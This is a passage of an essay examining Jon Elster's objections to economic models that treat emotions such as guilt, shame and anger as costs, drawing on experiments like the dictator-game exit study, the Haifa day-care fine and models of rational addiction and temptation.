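This depends on other people recognising the emotion. If A cannot tell the two kinds of B apart, A will trust B when more than half of all Bs are prone to guilt. The guilt-prone Bs then get 10, while the rest keep the money and get 14, so being prone to guilt becomes a disadvantage. Frank answered that blushing and other signs of emotion are hard to fake, so people can identify trustworthy partners better than chance.

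Elster objects that people may avoid someone known for their anger. If the farmer's temper also drives away two customers worth 8 each, the farmer loses 16 to save 10. How often this happens is an empirical question. It probably depends on how easily others can avoid the farmer, since a customer can find another farm but a neighbour usually has to stay.

Even when a bad temper is useful, the benefit comes from having the temper, not from choosing well while angry. Suppose a newcomer who has never heard of the farmer steals the crops. The farmer spends 15 on revenge, although the threat deterred nobody. If revenge is worth more than 15 to the farmer, this is still a good choice, and the additive model can describe it. But the farmer might instead be too angry to count the cost. That anger would deter an informed neighbour equally well, and would do so by impairing the farmer's choice. Hirshleifer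 and Frank's argument therefore explains why such impairments might survive, but is not evidence that they do not exist.

### Whether unemotional people judge accurately

Both Elster's objection and the replies to it can lead readers to compare emotional people with calm ones. In a 1996 article, Elster warned that an unemotional state is not necessarily unbiased. His evidence was "depressive realism", a finding from experiments by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. In such experiments, people can press a button to try to turn on a light, but the light comes on equally often whether they press it or not. Depressed people tended to recognise that they had no control, while others thought they had some, especially if the light came on often.

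The finding is less reliable than it first seemed. *Illusions of causality*, a 2015 review, says it has been replicated under many conditions, but *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* acknowledges that it cannot always be replicated. A 2019 study, *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, found no sign of it. The patients in that study had more symptoms of depression than the comparison group but judged their lack of control no more accurately.

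Where the effect does occur, depressed people may be accurate because they act less. Suppose a light comes on in 75 percent of 40 trials, whether or not anyone presses a button. An active person who presses in 36 trials sees the light come on 27 times after a press and only 3 times without one. A passive person who presses in 20 trials sees it come on 15 times after a press and 15 times without one, which makes it easier to notice that pressing has no effect.

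It is also unclear whether the others are always wrong. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found the effect only when the light came on often and the pauses between trials were long. Suppose a person presses in 20 of 40 trials, and the light comes on in 15 of the 20 trials with a press and 15 of the 20 without. Suppose there are also 40 pauses, in which nobody can press and the light stays off. Someone who counts the pauses is right to see a connection, because the light then comes on in 15 of 20 periods with a press but only 15 of 60 without one.

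Elster's warning does not depend on depressed people being accurate, though. In the 2019 study, neither patients nor healthy people had any control over the outcome they were trying to produce, but both thought they had more control when it occurred more often. Ordinary judgement was therefore biased without any strong emotion to explain it. To show that anger has distorted a belief, researchers have to compare the beliefs of both angry and calm people with the evidence, not just with each other.

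### Which claims contradict Elster

Elster's third condition for a rational act is that the person spends the right amount of effort on gathering evidence. An emotion helps a person do this when it ends pointless deliberation or interrupts a task because of a possible fire. Elster can accept both claims, because his objection is only that strong emotions often impair choice. He can also accept that a reputation for anger sometimes benefits the person who has it.

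Damasio's claim that people need emotions to decide well contradicts Elster's doubts on that point, but not necessarily his objection. A patient who feels too little and a lover who feels too much could both choose badly. The two views would conflict only if markers remained reliable when emotions were strong. The card game is a poor test of that because players feel at most mild unease over play money.

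Pfister and Böhm deny that there is an unemotional process of choice for emotions to impair. This seems to be a deeper disagreement with Elster, but his objection does not require such a process. The angry farmer who underrates the chance of an excellent harvest is mistaken no matter how people normally form such beliefs. Pfister and Böhm themselves call an emotion rational when people fear what is really dangerous or look forward to what will really make them happy, and Othello's jealousy fails that standard too.

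The evidence doesn't support the claim that emotions improve choice as a general rule, which would contradict Elster directly. Volz and Hertwig (2016), in *Emotions and decisions*, conclude that the effect of emotions depends on how well they fit the environment, and that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. In one study they describe, most people preferred Pepsi to Coke in a blind tasting but switched when they could see the brands. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex preferred Pepsi both times. The patients were more consistent, though an economist might reply that healthy people enjoy a familiar brand.

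Pham criticises Elster for concentrating on the intense emotions that classical writers describe and so overstating how much harm emotions do in general. This is a fair criticism of the scope of Elster's conclusion, but it leaves open whether intense emotions do the harm he attributes to them.

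## Is guilt a price?

Besides raising the problem of impaired choice, Elster questions whether the additive model is right to treat the moral emotions as costs and benefits. In a 1996 article he remarked that a person who treated shame as a cost would probably never feel it. If he is right, the model has a problem even with people whose judgement is unimpaired. Kaplow and Shavell say that guilt discourages bad behaviour in their model because they assume it is a negative source of utility. They do not argue for that assumption.

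The remark makes sense given Elster's view that shame starts from a bad opinion of one's own character, whereas guilt concerns something one has done. Someone might think, "Cheating my sister will cost me an evening of shame, and the money is worth more than that." This person does not seem to believe that cheating their sister would make them contemptible, and without that belief they have little to be ashamed of.

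But counting a pain in advance does not usually make it go away. A patient who decides that a root canal is worth the discomfort still feels it. Shy people turn down invitations to sing in public because they know how embarrassed they would be, and they still blush if their friends drag them on stage. Regarding shame as nothing more than a cost does seem incompatible with feeling it, but the additive model does not require anyone to regard it that way. An economist can enter shame as a cost to predict behaviour even if the person finds the act unthinkable. The remark is therefore a weak objection to a model meant only for prediction. It matters more by Elster's own standard, under which an explanation must identify what actually caused the act.

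Shame also differs from ordinary prices in what determines its size. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, suggests measuring contempt by how much people will give up to avoid dealing with someone. Suppose a shopkeeper cheats a customer, and two neighbours stop buying from him, though one has to pay 1 more at the next shop and the other 10 more. The shopkeeper loses the same sale in each case, but on Elster's account the second neighbour humiliates him more, because she is willing to lose more to avoid him.

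An economist could still write this down as a cost that depends on what the shopkeeper believes about his neighbours. But it would be odd to call it a price, because paying the price of something entitles a person to it, and a cheat isn't entitled to cheat even if he has felt thoroughly ashamed. So guilt and shame could be real costs without being prices.

### The guilt pill

In his argument about guilt, Elster imagines a pill that removes it. Suppose a theft would raise someone's utility by 10 units, the guilt would reduce it by 15, and buying the pill would reduce it by 1.

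| Option | Utility if guilt is only a cost |
|---|---|
| Do not steal | 0 |
| Steal | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Take the pill and steal | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If guilt is only a cost, a would-be thief should take a pill that removes guilt and then steal. Elster objects that anyone whom guilt could deter from stealing would also feel guilty about taking the pill. Castellani (2009), in *Review of Reason and Rationality*, describes a similar example from one of Elster's later books. It illustrates what Elster calls the principle of non-indirection, which is roughly that people who refuse to do something in one step will also refuse to do it in two.

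The argument works only if the would-be thief has no reason for honesty apart from guilt. If the thief also cares about the owner and counts the owner's loss as 12, then stealing with the pill is worth 10 − 1 − 12 = −3, and the additive model correctly predicts a refusal. A selfish person might also refuse. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue observe that people are short-sighted and give in to vices too easily. Guilt can compensate for this by making a vice unpleasant straight away. Someone who knows they are short-sighted may want to keep their guilt for the same reason they put their alarm clock across the bedroom. Refusing the pill would then show that guilt is a useful cost.

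Also, some people prone to guilt probably would not feel guilty about taking the pill. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* begins with Darin Strauss, who at eighteen hit and killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car. The police found that he was not at fault, and he did not blame himself for her death, but he felt guilty for decades. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* discusses similar cases, such as survivors who feel guilty about a benefit they did not ask for and could not have passed on to anyone. People like this might take the pill without guilt, or might feel that taking it would be disloyal to the dead. Strauss's guilt, as *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes it, was certainly a cost to him, but it was hardly the price of a choice, since he probably could not have stopped in time. Elster's claim is most plausible for guilt that the person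 thinks is deserved.

People sometimes do in two steps what they would not do in one. In an example of Elster's that Castellani mentions, German and Norwegian workers were too proud to let the state subsidise their wages, but accepted cheap electricity for their employer, even though the only purpose of the cheap electricity was to preserve their jobs. Similarly, a would-be thief who refuses a pill labelled "for guilt" might accept a few drinks before the theft, even though they would also dull his guilt.

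Economists can also reply that guilt about the pill is another cost. If that guilt costs 15, taking the pill and stealing is worth 10 − 1 − 15 = −6, and the person stays honest. But a second pill could remove the guilt about the first, and if the person would feel guilty about that one too, they would need a third. To avoid this regress, suppose one pill removes all guilt about both the theft and taking the pill. In the additive model, taking the pill and stealing is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 again.

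Someone who still refuses the pill cannot be trying to avoid later guilt or to end a pang they feel now, since the pill would do both. They most likely refuse because they think stealing is wrong. An economist can record this as a preference against stealing, because utility in the sense of preference covers any motive, but it would no longer be a psychic cost. The argument therefore counts against the claim that guilt alone keeps people honest, if some people really would refuse such a pill. Elster and everyone who agrees with him rely on intuition for that premise.

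### Guilt about avoiding guilt

Noor and Ren built their model around the kind of guilt that Elster's argument depends on. Besides the passer-by who crosses the street to avoid a charity collector, they give the example of someone who thinks he ought to confess a wrong to a friend. He will feel guilty if he meets the friend and says nothing, but also if he avoids the friend. Noor and Ren treat the wish to avoid guilt as a temptation because acting on it also causes guilt.

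Noor and Ren's second argument is that if it were right to commit oneself to a bad act to escape guilt, it should also be right to commit oneself to a slightly worse act for the same reason. They find this absurd, because the person would be giving up a set of options all better than the one they end up with.

In their formulas, guilt is how far the chosen act falls short of the best available act, by the person's own standards. They deliberately leave guilt out of those standards and let it affect only how tempting a situation is. When people judge which situation would be best, they count the value of what they would end up doing and the strain of resisting temptation, but not how guilty they would feel.

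Suppose giving is worth 10 by a person's own standards, keeping the money is worth 0, and the temptation to keep it has a strength of 8. If the collector asks, the person gives, because 10 is more than 8. Resisting the temptation takes 8 units of effort, so meeting the collector is worth 10 − 8 = 2 by those standards. Crossing the street is worth 0, and the guilt of crossing is the shortfall of 2.

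If the temptation instead had a strength of 15, the person would keep the money even when asked. Meeting the collector and crossing the street would then both be worth 0, and the formula would imply no guilt about crossing. But in Noor and Ren's own example, the person expects to refuse the collector and still feels guilty about crossing.

The model leads to the same regress as the pill. If crossing the street causes guilt, moving to a neighbourhood without collectors might too, and so might planning the move. Noor and Ren stop the regress by assuming that temptation is weaker when people choose well in advance.

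This shows that economists can assume people maximise and still represent someone who feels guilty about avoiding guilt, so utility theory can accommodate Elster's example. But Noor and Ren do this by giving each person a standard of conduct that is not a feeling and does not count guilt as a cost. They end up agreeing with Elster on the narrower point that guilt is not only a cost.

### Paying to leave unseen

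People seem to take guilt into account before they act. Kotabe, Righetti and Hofmann (2019), in *How Anticipated Emotions Guide Self-Control Judgments*, propose that people facing a temptation consider how strong their later feelings will be and how long they will last. Pleasure and frustration should fade quickly, while guilt and pride should last longer. A dessert that brings 8 units of pleasure per hour for one hour and 2 units of guilt per hour for six hours would then have a net value of 8 − 12 = −4. But people who expect to feel guilty about eating a dessert usually also think they shouldn't eat it, so it is hard to tell whether they refuse because of the expected guilt or because of that belief.

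Experimenters can learn more by giving people a way to escape the feeling without doing anything good. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes did this in 2006 with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide 10 dollars with another player, who has no say. They let dictators leave with 9 dollars instead. The other player would then get nothing and would never learn there had been a game. About a third of the dictators left.

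No one who cared only about money would leave, since a dictator could keep all 10. Someone who cared only about how much each player got wouldn't leave either, since keeping 9 and giving 1 is better for the other player and no worse for the dictator. Leaving is almost exactly the "slightly worse act" that Noor and Ren thought nobody could consider right, so they would have to say that these dictators gave in to a temptation.

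In another version, the other player would never have learned about the game, because any gift would have arrived as part of the payment for a different task. Almost no dictators paid to leave this version. They were apparently willing to keep the money as long as nobody knew there had been any to share. This fits both guilt aversion and shame. In his 2005 article, Elster says that people follow moral norms even when nobody is watching, but follow social norms only when others can see what they do. By that test, the dictators who left the earlier version were trying to escape a social norm.

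Many of them probably paid the dollar to feel better, since it is hard to see what else it bought. Some may have wanted to spare the other player a disappointment, which would be a kind motive, though an odd one for someone leaving with all the money. The simplest version of Noor and Ren's model fits less well. In both versions of the game, staying means keeping the money when a better act was available, so dictators should have been tempted to leave both. To explain the difference, the model would need the added assumption that people feel less obliged to share with someone who expects nothing.

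### Avoiding the collector

The field experiment behind the "do not disturb" dispute is a 2012 study by Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier. They sent people door to door to collect for charity. Some households found a flyer on their door beforehand with the time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 9 and 25 percent. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by between 28 and 42 percent, and most of the lost gifts were under 10 dollars.

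Many of the people who would have made small gifts seem to have wanted mainly to avoid the discomfort of saying no. They could get the same relief by donating or by not answering the door, just as Becker's passer-by can by giving or crossing the street. Larger gifts declined less, so those donors presumably had other reasons for giving. Some people may also not have answered because they were busy, but this would not explain why people gave when they had no warning.

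In the supermarket study by Andreoni and colleagues, shoppers avoided the collectors only when the collectors asked them directly for a gift. They were probably avoiding having to refuse someone to their face, rather than guilt about poverty. A silent collector with a bell reminds people of the poor just as well, so shoppers avoiding that guilt would have avoided the silent collectors too.

These people did something close to taking Elster's pill, so the experiments count against the strong claim that anyone susceptible to guilt would refuse to escape it. They do not refute Noor and Ren's weaker claim that escaping causes some guilt of its own, because the experimenters did not measure how people felt after avoiding the door. Like the workers with the cheap electricity, people may also find it easier to escape guilt when what they do does not look like an escape, and ignoring a doorbell looks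 more ordinary than swallowing a pill in order to rob someone.

### Getting rid of guilt afterwards

Psychologists at the University of Basel have tested something like a real guilt pill. According to PsyPost's *Placebos reduce feelings of guilt even when people know they're taking one* (2023), 112 volunteers wrote about a time they had been unfair to someone they loved, a task meant to make them feel guilty. One group then took a blue pill that they thought contained a drug against guilt. Another took the same pill knowing it was a placebo, and had been told that placebos can help through the mind's effect on the body. A third group got nothing. The university's account, *Placebos reduce feelings of guilt* (Kern, 2023), reports that the pill reduced guilt even among people who knew it was a placebo.

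So a pill can relieve guilt, and ordinary volunteers are willing to take one. But these volunteers had already done the wrong, and nothing they did next depended on the pill. Accepting relief from guilt about an old quarrel is easier than removing guilt in advance to start a new one. The experimenters also decided who would get the pill, so we can learn little from the study about how much people want such relief.

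People can apparently reduce guilt by suffering as well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scales of Justice* describes an experiment in which some volunteers wrote about a time they had shut someone out, and others about an ordinary event. They then held a hand in either ice water or warm water for as long as they could. Those who had written about shutting someone out kept their hand in the ice water longer, and felt less guilty after the pain.

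The ice water did not help the person they had shut out. This is hard to reconcile with models in which guilt depends on what the beggar receives or on another person's disappointment. The volunteers acted more like Elster's tax cheat, who burns the money. An economist could say that they accepted the pain to relieve their guilt. But they would have had to know that cold water relieves guilt, and nobody had told them. They may just have felt that they deserved to suffer, in which case they did not endure the pain for the relief that followed.

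The two experiments also suggest different things about guilt. If people needed to suffer or make amends before they could feel better, guilt would be like a debt, and a painless pill should not relieve it. But the Basel placebo did relieve guilt, at least mild guilt about a remembered quarrel.

### A fine for late parents

If guilt is one price among others, adding a second price should make people behave better. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about 3 dollars, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at these centres rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

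An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for simple addition. Suppose an extra half hour is worth 12 to a parent, and keeping the teacher waiting causes guilt of 15. The parent comes on time. A fine of 10 should raise the total cost of being late to 25 and give the parent even more reason to be on time. But if the parent thinks of the fine as a fee for extra childcare, the guilt disappears, being late costs only 10, and the parent comes half an hour late.

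On this reading, the parents' guilt was not a price. It depended on their belief that they were taking advantage of the teacher, and the fine, a real price, removed that belief. An economist can fit this into the additive model by making guilt depend on whether there is a fine, much as Ayres and colleagues allow a law to weaken guilt. But the economist then has to know what the fine means to parents before predicting what they will do.

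But Gneezy and Rustichini did not measure guilt, and they offered another explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would respond to repeated lateness, and might have feared losing their place. They learned from the 10-shekel fine that the worst penalty was mild. They still knew this after the fine was removed, which would explain why lateness stayed high. Since both explanations fit the results, the study does not show whether punctual parents had been trying to avoid guilt or had simply thought it wrong to keep a teacher waiting.

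Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach found a similar pattern in a laboratory game that didn't have this uncertainty about penalties. In Elster's account, an investor could send up to 10 units to a trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, the investor asked for an amount back, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one condition the investor could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than that amount.

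| Condition | How much trustees returned |
|---|---|
| Investor could threaten a fine but did not | Most |
| No fine was possible | In between |
| Investor threatened a fine | Least |

Trustees knew exactly what the penalty was, so they had nothing to learn about it. Some may have treated the 4 units as the price of keeping the rest. Elster suggests instead that distrust tends to bring about the behaviour people fear, and a trustee who resents the threat need not have felt guilt before it. The game strengthens the case that a penalty can displace a better motive, but it does not show that this motive is guilt.

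### Whether people act for the glow

The same question arises about the warm glow, the good feeling that comes from helping others. Some claim that people help in order to get this feeling. In 2005 Elster wrote that this claim had long been "a piece of dogmatic cynicism", because its defenders would have had to measure the glow and show that it was the aim of the act. He thought brain scans had begun to make this possible.

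He was impressed by an experiment that Dominique de Quervain, Fehr and others published in 2004. Players whose partner had treated them ungenerously in a trust game could punish the partner by taking money away. In one condition punishing was free, and in another the punisher had to pay for it. Before punishing, players thought hard about it for a minute while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In both conditions, players with more activity in reward-related circuits punished more.

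That correlation could mean that deciding to punish brings satisfaction, or that people punish because they expect satisfaction. To separate the two, the experimenters looked at the 11 players who had imposed the largest possible punishment when it was free. These players had all punished equally, so that could not explain the differences in their brain activity. Those with more activity in the reward circuits went on to punish more heavily when they had to pay. Elster accepted this as evidence that they punished because they expected it to feel good.

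Elster accepted this with reservations. These players were punishing someone who had wronged them, which is closer to revenge than to generosity. He wanted to know whether the same pattern would appear when people punish on behalf of a stranger or reward someone for behaving well.

Elster may have conceded too much even for revenge. Suppose some players want more than others to see the partner suffer. The prospect will please them more, and they will pay more for it, but the pleasure comes from getting what they want and is not their goal. The parents of a sick child would be delighted at the prospect of a cure, and the most delighted might pay the most, but it would be strange to conclude that they are paying for the delight. The correlation is also fragile because it is based on only 11 people.

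In his lectures a few years later, Elster rejected the general claim that pleasure is the ultimate aim of every action. He argued that a person who fights for a cause does not do it for personal pleasure, even if overestimating the chance of victory makes the fight more enjoyable. He also called the warm glow the "Valmont effect", after the seducer in Laclos's novel *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, who rescues a poor family to impress a woman and is surprised at how pleasant it feels. The name fits the idea of pleasure as a by-product well, but it fits less well with Elster's claim that people can enjoy the glow only if they think they acted for the sake of others, since Valmont knew he had acted to impress the woman.

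Keeping a sacrifice secret does not establish its motive either. In *Le désintéressement*, Elster (2008) gives the example of Jacques Necker, a minister of Louis XVI who refused a salary. Necker's daughter attributed this to his love of being well regarded. Elster points out that even if Necker had hidden the sacrifice from the public, he could still have made it to look good in his own eyes. People who give anonymously in laboratory experiments may have the same motive.

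In principle, a variant of the guilt pill would be a better test. A player who has been cheated would be offered the full satisfaction of revenge for half the cost of punishing, while the cheat keeps the money. Someone who punishes only for the feeling should accept. Elster proposed a more practical test, in which people can punish a cheat who will never find out that he was punished. This would remove one source of satisfaction, knowing that the cheat knows. Elster conjectured that if people still paid to punish him, their motive would be more impartial and the warm glow would be a less convincing explanation of it.

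## Can impairment be written back into a utility function?

An economist can accept everything Elster observes about angry or frightened people and still deny that they choose badly. The economist can argue that someone who seems impaired is maximising a richer utility function, perhaps one whose weights shift with emotion or one that includes the strain of holding back. Economists and psychologists have proposed several such functions. Some do not allow for mistaken choices, but others include a term for error, and anyone who adopts one of those concedes much of Elster's point.

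### Utility that depends on the person's state

An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. State-dependent utility extends this idea to emotions, by letting the weights in the utility function change with the person's condition. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, writes total utility as a sum over time:

U = Σ u(xₜ, αₜ, t)

Here xₜ is what the person consumes or does at time t, and αₜ is the strength of "visceral factors" such as hunger, pain, craving and anger. These factors affect utility in two ways. Anger, for example, is usually unpleasant whatever the person does, and it also makes aggressive acts more attractive.

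An economist could say that an angry person who hits back is like a hungry person who eats. Loewenstein grants that one could formally treat visceral factors as part of a person's tastes, but he thinks this would hide important differences between the two. Visceral factors change quickly with circumstances, and it makes sense to ask whether someone would be better off calm than angry with the same consumption, whereas it is unclear what it would mean to be better off with different tastes. He therefore separates the "actual value" of an act, which behaviour reveals, from its "desired value", which reflects what the person thinks is in their own interest. He proposes that the gap grows as the feeling gets stronger. For example, people who are slightly sleepy may sensibly go home early, but extreme sleepiness can make them fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

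One of his examples is a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski, in which most of the pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth, but most changed their minds once labour became painful. Suppose that pain relief during labour is worth 10 and the drug's drawbacks amount to 6. A woman who foresees the pain correctly will plan to take the drug, since 10 − 6 = 4. A change of state therefore can't explain the reversal on its own. But if she counts the future pain at only half its strength, the drug seems worth 5 − 6 = −1, and she refuses it until the pain begins.

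The woman in this example makes her mistake while calm and corrects it while in pain. This helps the economist, because it shows that a reversal under strong feeling need not be an impairment. But the same reversal would occur if she had foreseen the pain perfectly and it then drove her to a choice she had good reason to avoid.

### Rational addiction

Elster compares strong emotion with craving, so a theory in which addicts choose well would weaken his case. Becker and Murphy (1988) offer one in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. Utility at each moment is u(y, c, S), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that builds up with past use and gradually wears off. A larger stock of a harmful drug makes the person worse off but also makes another dose more valuable. The person knows this and chooses the plan with the highest discounted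 utility over their lifetime.

This can lead to a miserable but rational smoker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year is worth 0 to a non-smoker. Someone who smoked last year gets −1 from smoking again and −5 from stopping, but after a year without cigarettes they are back at 0. If each year counts for 75 percent as much as the one before, smoking forever is worth −4 and stopping is worth −5, so the smoker continues.

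Such a person would start smoking if, say, a divorce made the first year of smoking worth 3.5. Starting would then be worth 3.5 − 0.75 × 4 = 0.5, which is better than not starting. A more patient person, for whom each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, would not start. If they were already addicted, they would stop, because smoking forever would be worth −10.

The impatient smoker is worse off in every later year than a non-smoker, but has made no mistake. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, since unhappiness is one reason people become addicted, but argue that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs. Becker and Murphy can also explain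 why people end strong addictions abruptly. When each dose greatly increases the value of the next, cutting down slowly may be worse than continuing or stopping at once.

The theory predicts that news of a future price rise will reduce smoking now, because smoking now makes smoking next year more attractive. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier evidence for this was fragile, but finds strong support in a new test that used cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. Smokers evidently look ahead to some extent, but Elster never claimed that addicts stop choosing, and a person can look ahead and still give in to a craving against their better judgement.

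Elster has objected that Becker and Murphy's theory does not fit the ambivalence of many addicts, who want help in controlling themselves. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with others, including a 1979 model of Elster's, in which different personalities fight for control of a person's behaviour. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's present and future choices form one consistent plan, so a smoker has no reason to pay a friend to hide the cigarettes.

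### Ainslie's competing rewards

The psychiatrist George Ainslie keeps the idea that people choose whatever promises the most reward, but drops the assumption that they follow a single plan. In standard economic theory, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, so the passage of time alone never changes which of two rewards looks better. Ainslie (2006), in *Emotion*, argues that people and animals instead discount hyperbolically, so value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Dividing a reward by 1 plus the delay has this effect, as in the earlier example of a plan to wait for the larger reward.

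Suppose an employee meets a rival every Monday. Losing her temper would bring 6 units of satisfaction immediately, while staying calm would bring 15 units of goodwill two days later.

| When she compares the options | Losing her temper | Staying calm |
|---|---|---|
| A week before the meeting | 6/8 = 0.75 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| A day before | 6/2 = 3 | 15/4 = 3.75 |
| In the meeting | 6/1 = 6 | 15/3 = 5 |

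Her preference changes eight hours before the meeting, although she has learned nothing new. Ainslie thinks she can resist by treating today's choice as a precedent. If she expects to act the same way at the next two meetings, losing her temper each time is worth 6 + 0.75 + 0.4 = 7.15 today, while staying calm is worth 5 + 1.5 + 0.88 = 7.38. With standard discounting, grouping the meetings this way would not change her choice.

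Ainslie applied this approach to Elster's theory in his 2021 commentary, *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*. He sees no conflict between Elster's account of emotion and rational-choice theory. Most psychologists treat fear or anger as a reflex-like response to a trigger, but Ainslie regards triggers as offers that people can sometimes refuse. When another driver cuts him off, he notices himself testing whether getting angry or ignoring it would be more rewarding. In his view, even panic has a brief reward that draws attention to it, somewhat as an itch makes people want to scratch.

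He supports this with an experiment on monkeys whose hearts sped up at a signal for an electric shock. He and a colleague reversed this response with operant training, which changes a response through its consequences. People can also learn to resist panic. These findings suggest that consequences can shape emotional reactions, but not that people normally get frightened because fear is rewarding.

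Ainslie explains the urgency Elster describes as the strain of holding back, like that of a dog waiting for the signal to fetch. In one of Elster's examples, acting now earns 3 and acting later earns 4, and both rewards arrive at the same time. A strain of 1.5 would reduce the 4 to 2.5, so the person would be right to act at once. Similarly, the angry person in the fight example would be right not to look at the opponent first if the strain of holding back exceeded 12.5. Ainslie adds that people may hurry to retaliate because they know they will enjoy it less once their anger has faded.

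This is a real alternative to Elster's view of haste, since self-control takes effort. It works less well for beliefs. Ainslie discusses peasants who, in one of the revolutions Elster describes, believed rumours about brigands destroying their crops. He suggests that anger may have been the most rewarding emotion available to them, and that the rumours gave them a definite reason to feel it. That might explain why they found the rumours attractive, but they would still have acted on beliefs that did not fit the evidence. Ainslie's claim that there is no conflict therefore holds only if rational choice means pursuing reward, which is a looser definition than Elster's.

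### Beliefs that feel good

Economists have also modelled false beliefs as something people choose. George Akerlof and William Dickens did this in 1982 for workers in dangerous jobs. Workers who persuade themselves that the job is safe feel less fear, but may later turn down safety equipment they should buy. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published a more general model in 2005. Their agents enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, and hold the beliefs that best balance this pleasure against the losses from bad decisions caused by optimism.

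Suppose a lover has a 40 percent chance of being loved in return. Each percentage point by which the lover overestimates this chance brings 0.2 units of pleasure, but an error of d points leads to bad decisions that reduce utility by d²/100 units. For the first point, that reduction is only 0.01 units, so being slightly deluded raises utility overall. The best error is 10 points, which brings 2 units of pleasure and loses 1 unit through bad decisions.

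On this reply, the lover does misjudge the odds, which is more than Becker and Murphy concede to Elster, but the misjudgement does not make the lover worse off overall.

Elster's objection to treating the passer-by's view of the beggar as a choice also applies to beliefs adopted for pleasure. A lover who knew that they had raised their estimate of the odds from 40 to 50 percent for the pleasure of it would no longer believe the higher figure. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that a person can decide to believe something only if they then forget the decision.

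Economists can answer that the choice need not be conscious, and that people may end up with the beliefs they would have chosen. This avoids the paradox, but the economist then needs another process to explain why the error stays near 10 points instead of growing to 40. Elster agrees that facts limit wishful thinking, but such a limit need not keep the error at the level that best balances costs and benefits.

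The two views differ on what should happen when the cost of an error rises. If that cost doubles to d²/50, the best exaggeration falls from 10 points to 5. A delusion that did not respond to its cost would not look much like something chosen for its benefits. Othello's jealousy is also hard to explain with the theory, because it brings him no pleasure and leads him to a terrible decision.

### Temptation as a cost

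Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed another approach in 2001, in which an option can make people worse off even if they never choose it. Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman (2012), in *Willpower*, describe it as a theory of "temptation costs". The value of a set of options A is:

W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both x and y range over the options in A. The function u measures how good an option is by the person's own standards, and v measures how tempting it is, as in Noor and Ren's model of guilt, which builds on this one. The last term subtracts the value of v for the most tempting option in A, so anyone who picks something less tempting bears a cost of self-control.

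Suppose somebody receives an insulting message. A polite reply has a u of 12 and a v of 0, while a furious reply has a u of 0 and a v of 5. With both replies available, the person writes politely, and the situation is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If a friend takes over the correspondence and can only reply politely, the situation is worth 12. The person would therefore give up as much as 5 units of utility for the friend's help, even though they would have replied politely anyway. If the furious reply had a v of 15, they would send it, and the situation would be worth 15 − 15 = 0.

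This model explains ambivalence, which Becker and Murphy's does not, but in it anger still causes no failure of reasoning. The person compares the replies correctly in both cases, and the furious message is the best choice once the strain of resisting is counted.

### Mistakes set off by cues

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, treat much drug use as a mistake. They assume that experience makes users sensitive to certain cues, and that a cue can put them into a "hot" mode in which they take the drug whatever they would prefer. In a "cold" mode, they understand this weakness and plan around it. Apart from adjustments at the lowest and highest levels of addiction, the value of being at level s is:

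V(s) = max { u + σb + δ[(1 − σ)V(s − 1) + σV(s + 1)] }

The user chooses a way of life with value u and decides whether to try to abstain. The immediate benefit of the drug is b, and the probability of taking it is σ. This probability is 1 for someone who intends to take the drug, 0 for someone in a clinic, and p for someone outside a clinic who intends to abstain, where p is the chance that a cue will override the decision. Taking the drug raises addiction by one level and abstaining lowers it by one. The weight on the future is δ.

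Suppose the drug brings an immediate benefit of 5. The discounted future is worth 50 after abstaining and 40 after taking the drug. Taking it is therefore worth 5 + 40 = 45, and abstaining is worth 50.

| Plan | Value of the way of life | Chance of taking the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out and take the drug | 6 | 100% | 51 |
| Go out and try to abstain | 6 | 50% | 53.5 |
| Stay in and try to abstain | 5 | 10% | 54.5 |
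| Enter a clinic | 2 | 0% | 52 |

The user stays in, but still has a 10 percent chance of doing something they would rather not do. If cues had no effect, they could go out and abstain, for a total of 56. Bernheim and Rangel prove that removing the hot mode benefits a person who is exposed to cues and would not choose to take the drug, but makes no difference to someone who would always choose to take it.

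The probability p plays a choice role in Elster's sense because it changes what the user does without changing the value of the drug or of abstaining. An insult could work like a cue and make an angry person strike regardless of what they want. In the 2002 version of their theory, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel start from the premise that attention and similar mechanisms affect behaviour independently of preferences. They still use the mathematics of maximisation, but only for the planning a person does while cold. Economists who adopt this model therefore concede Elster's objection.

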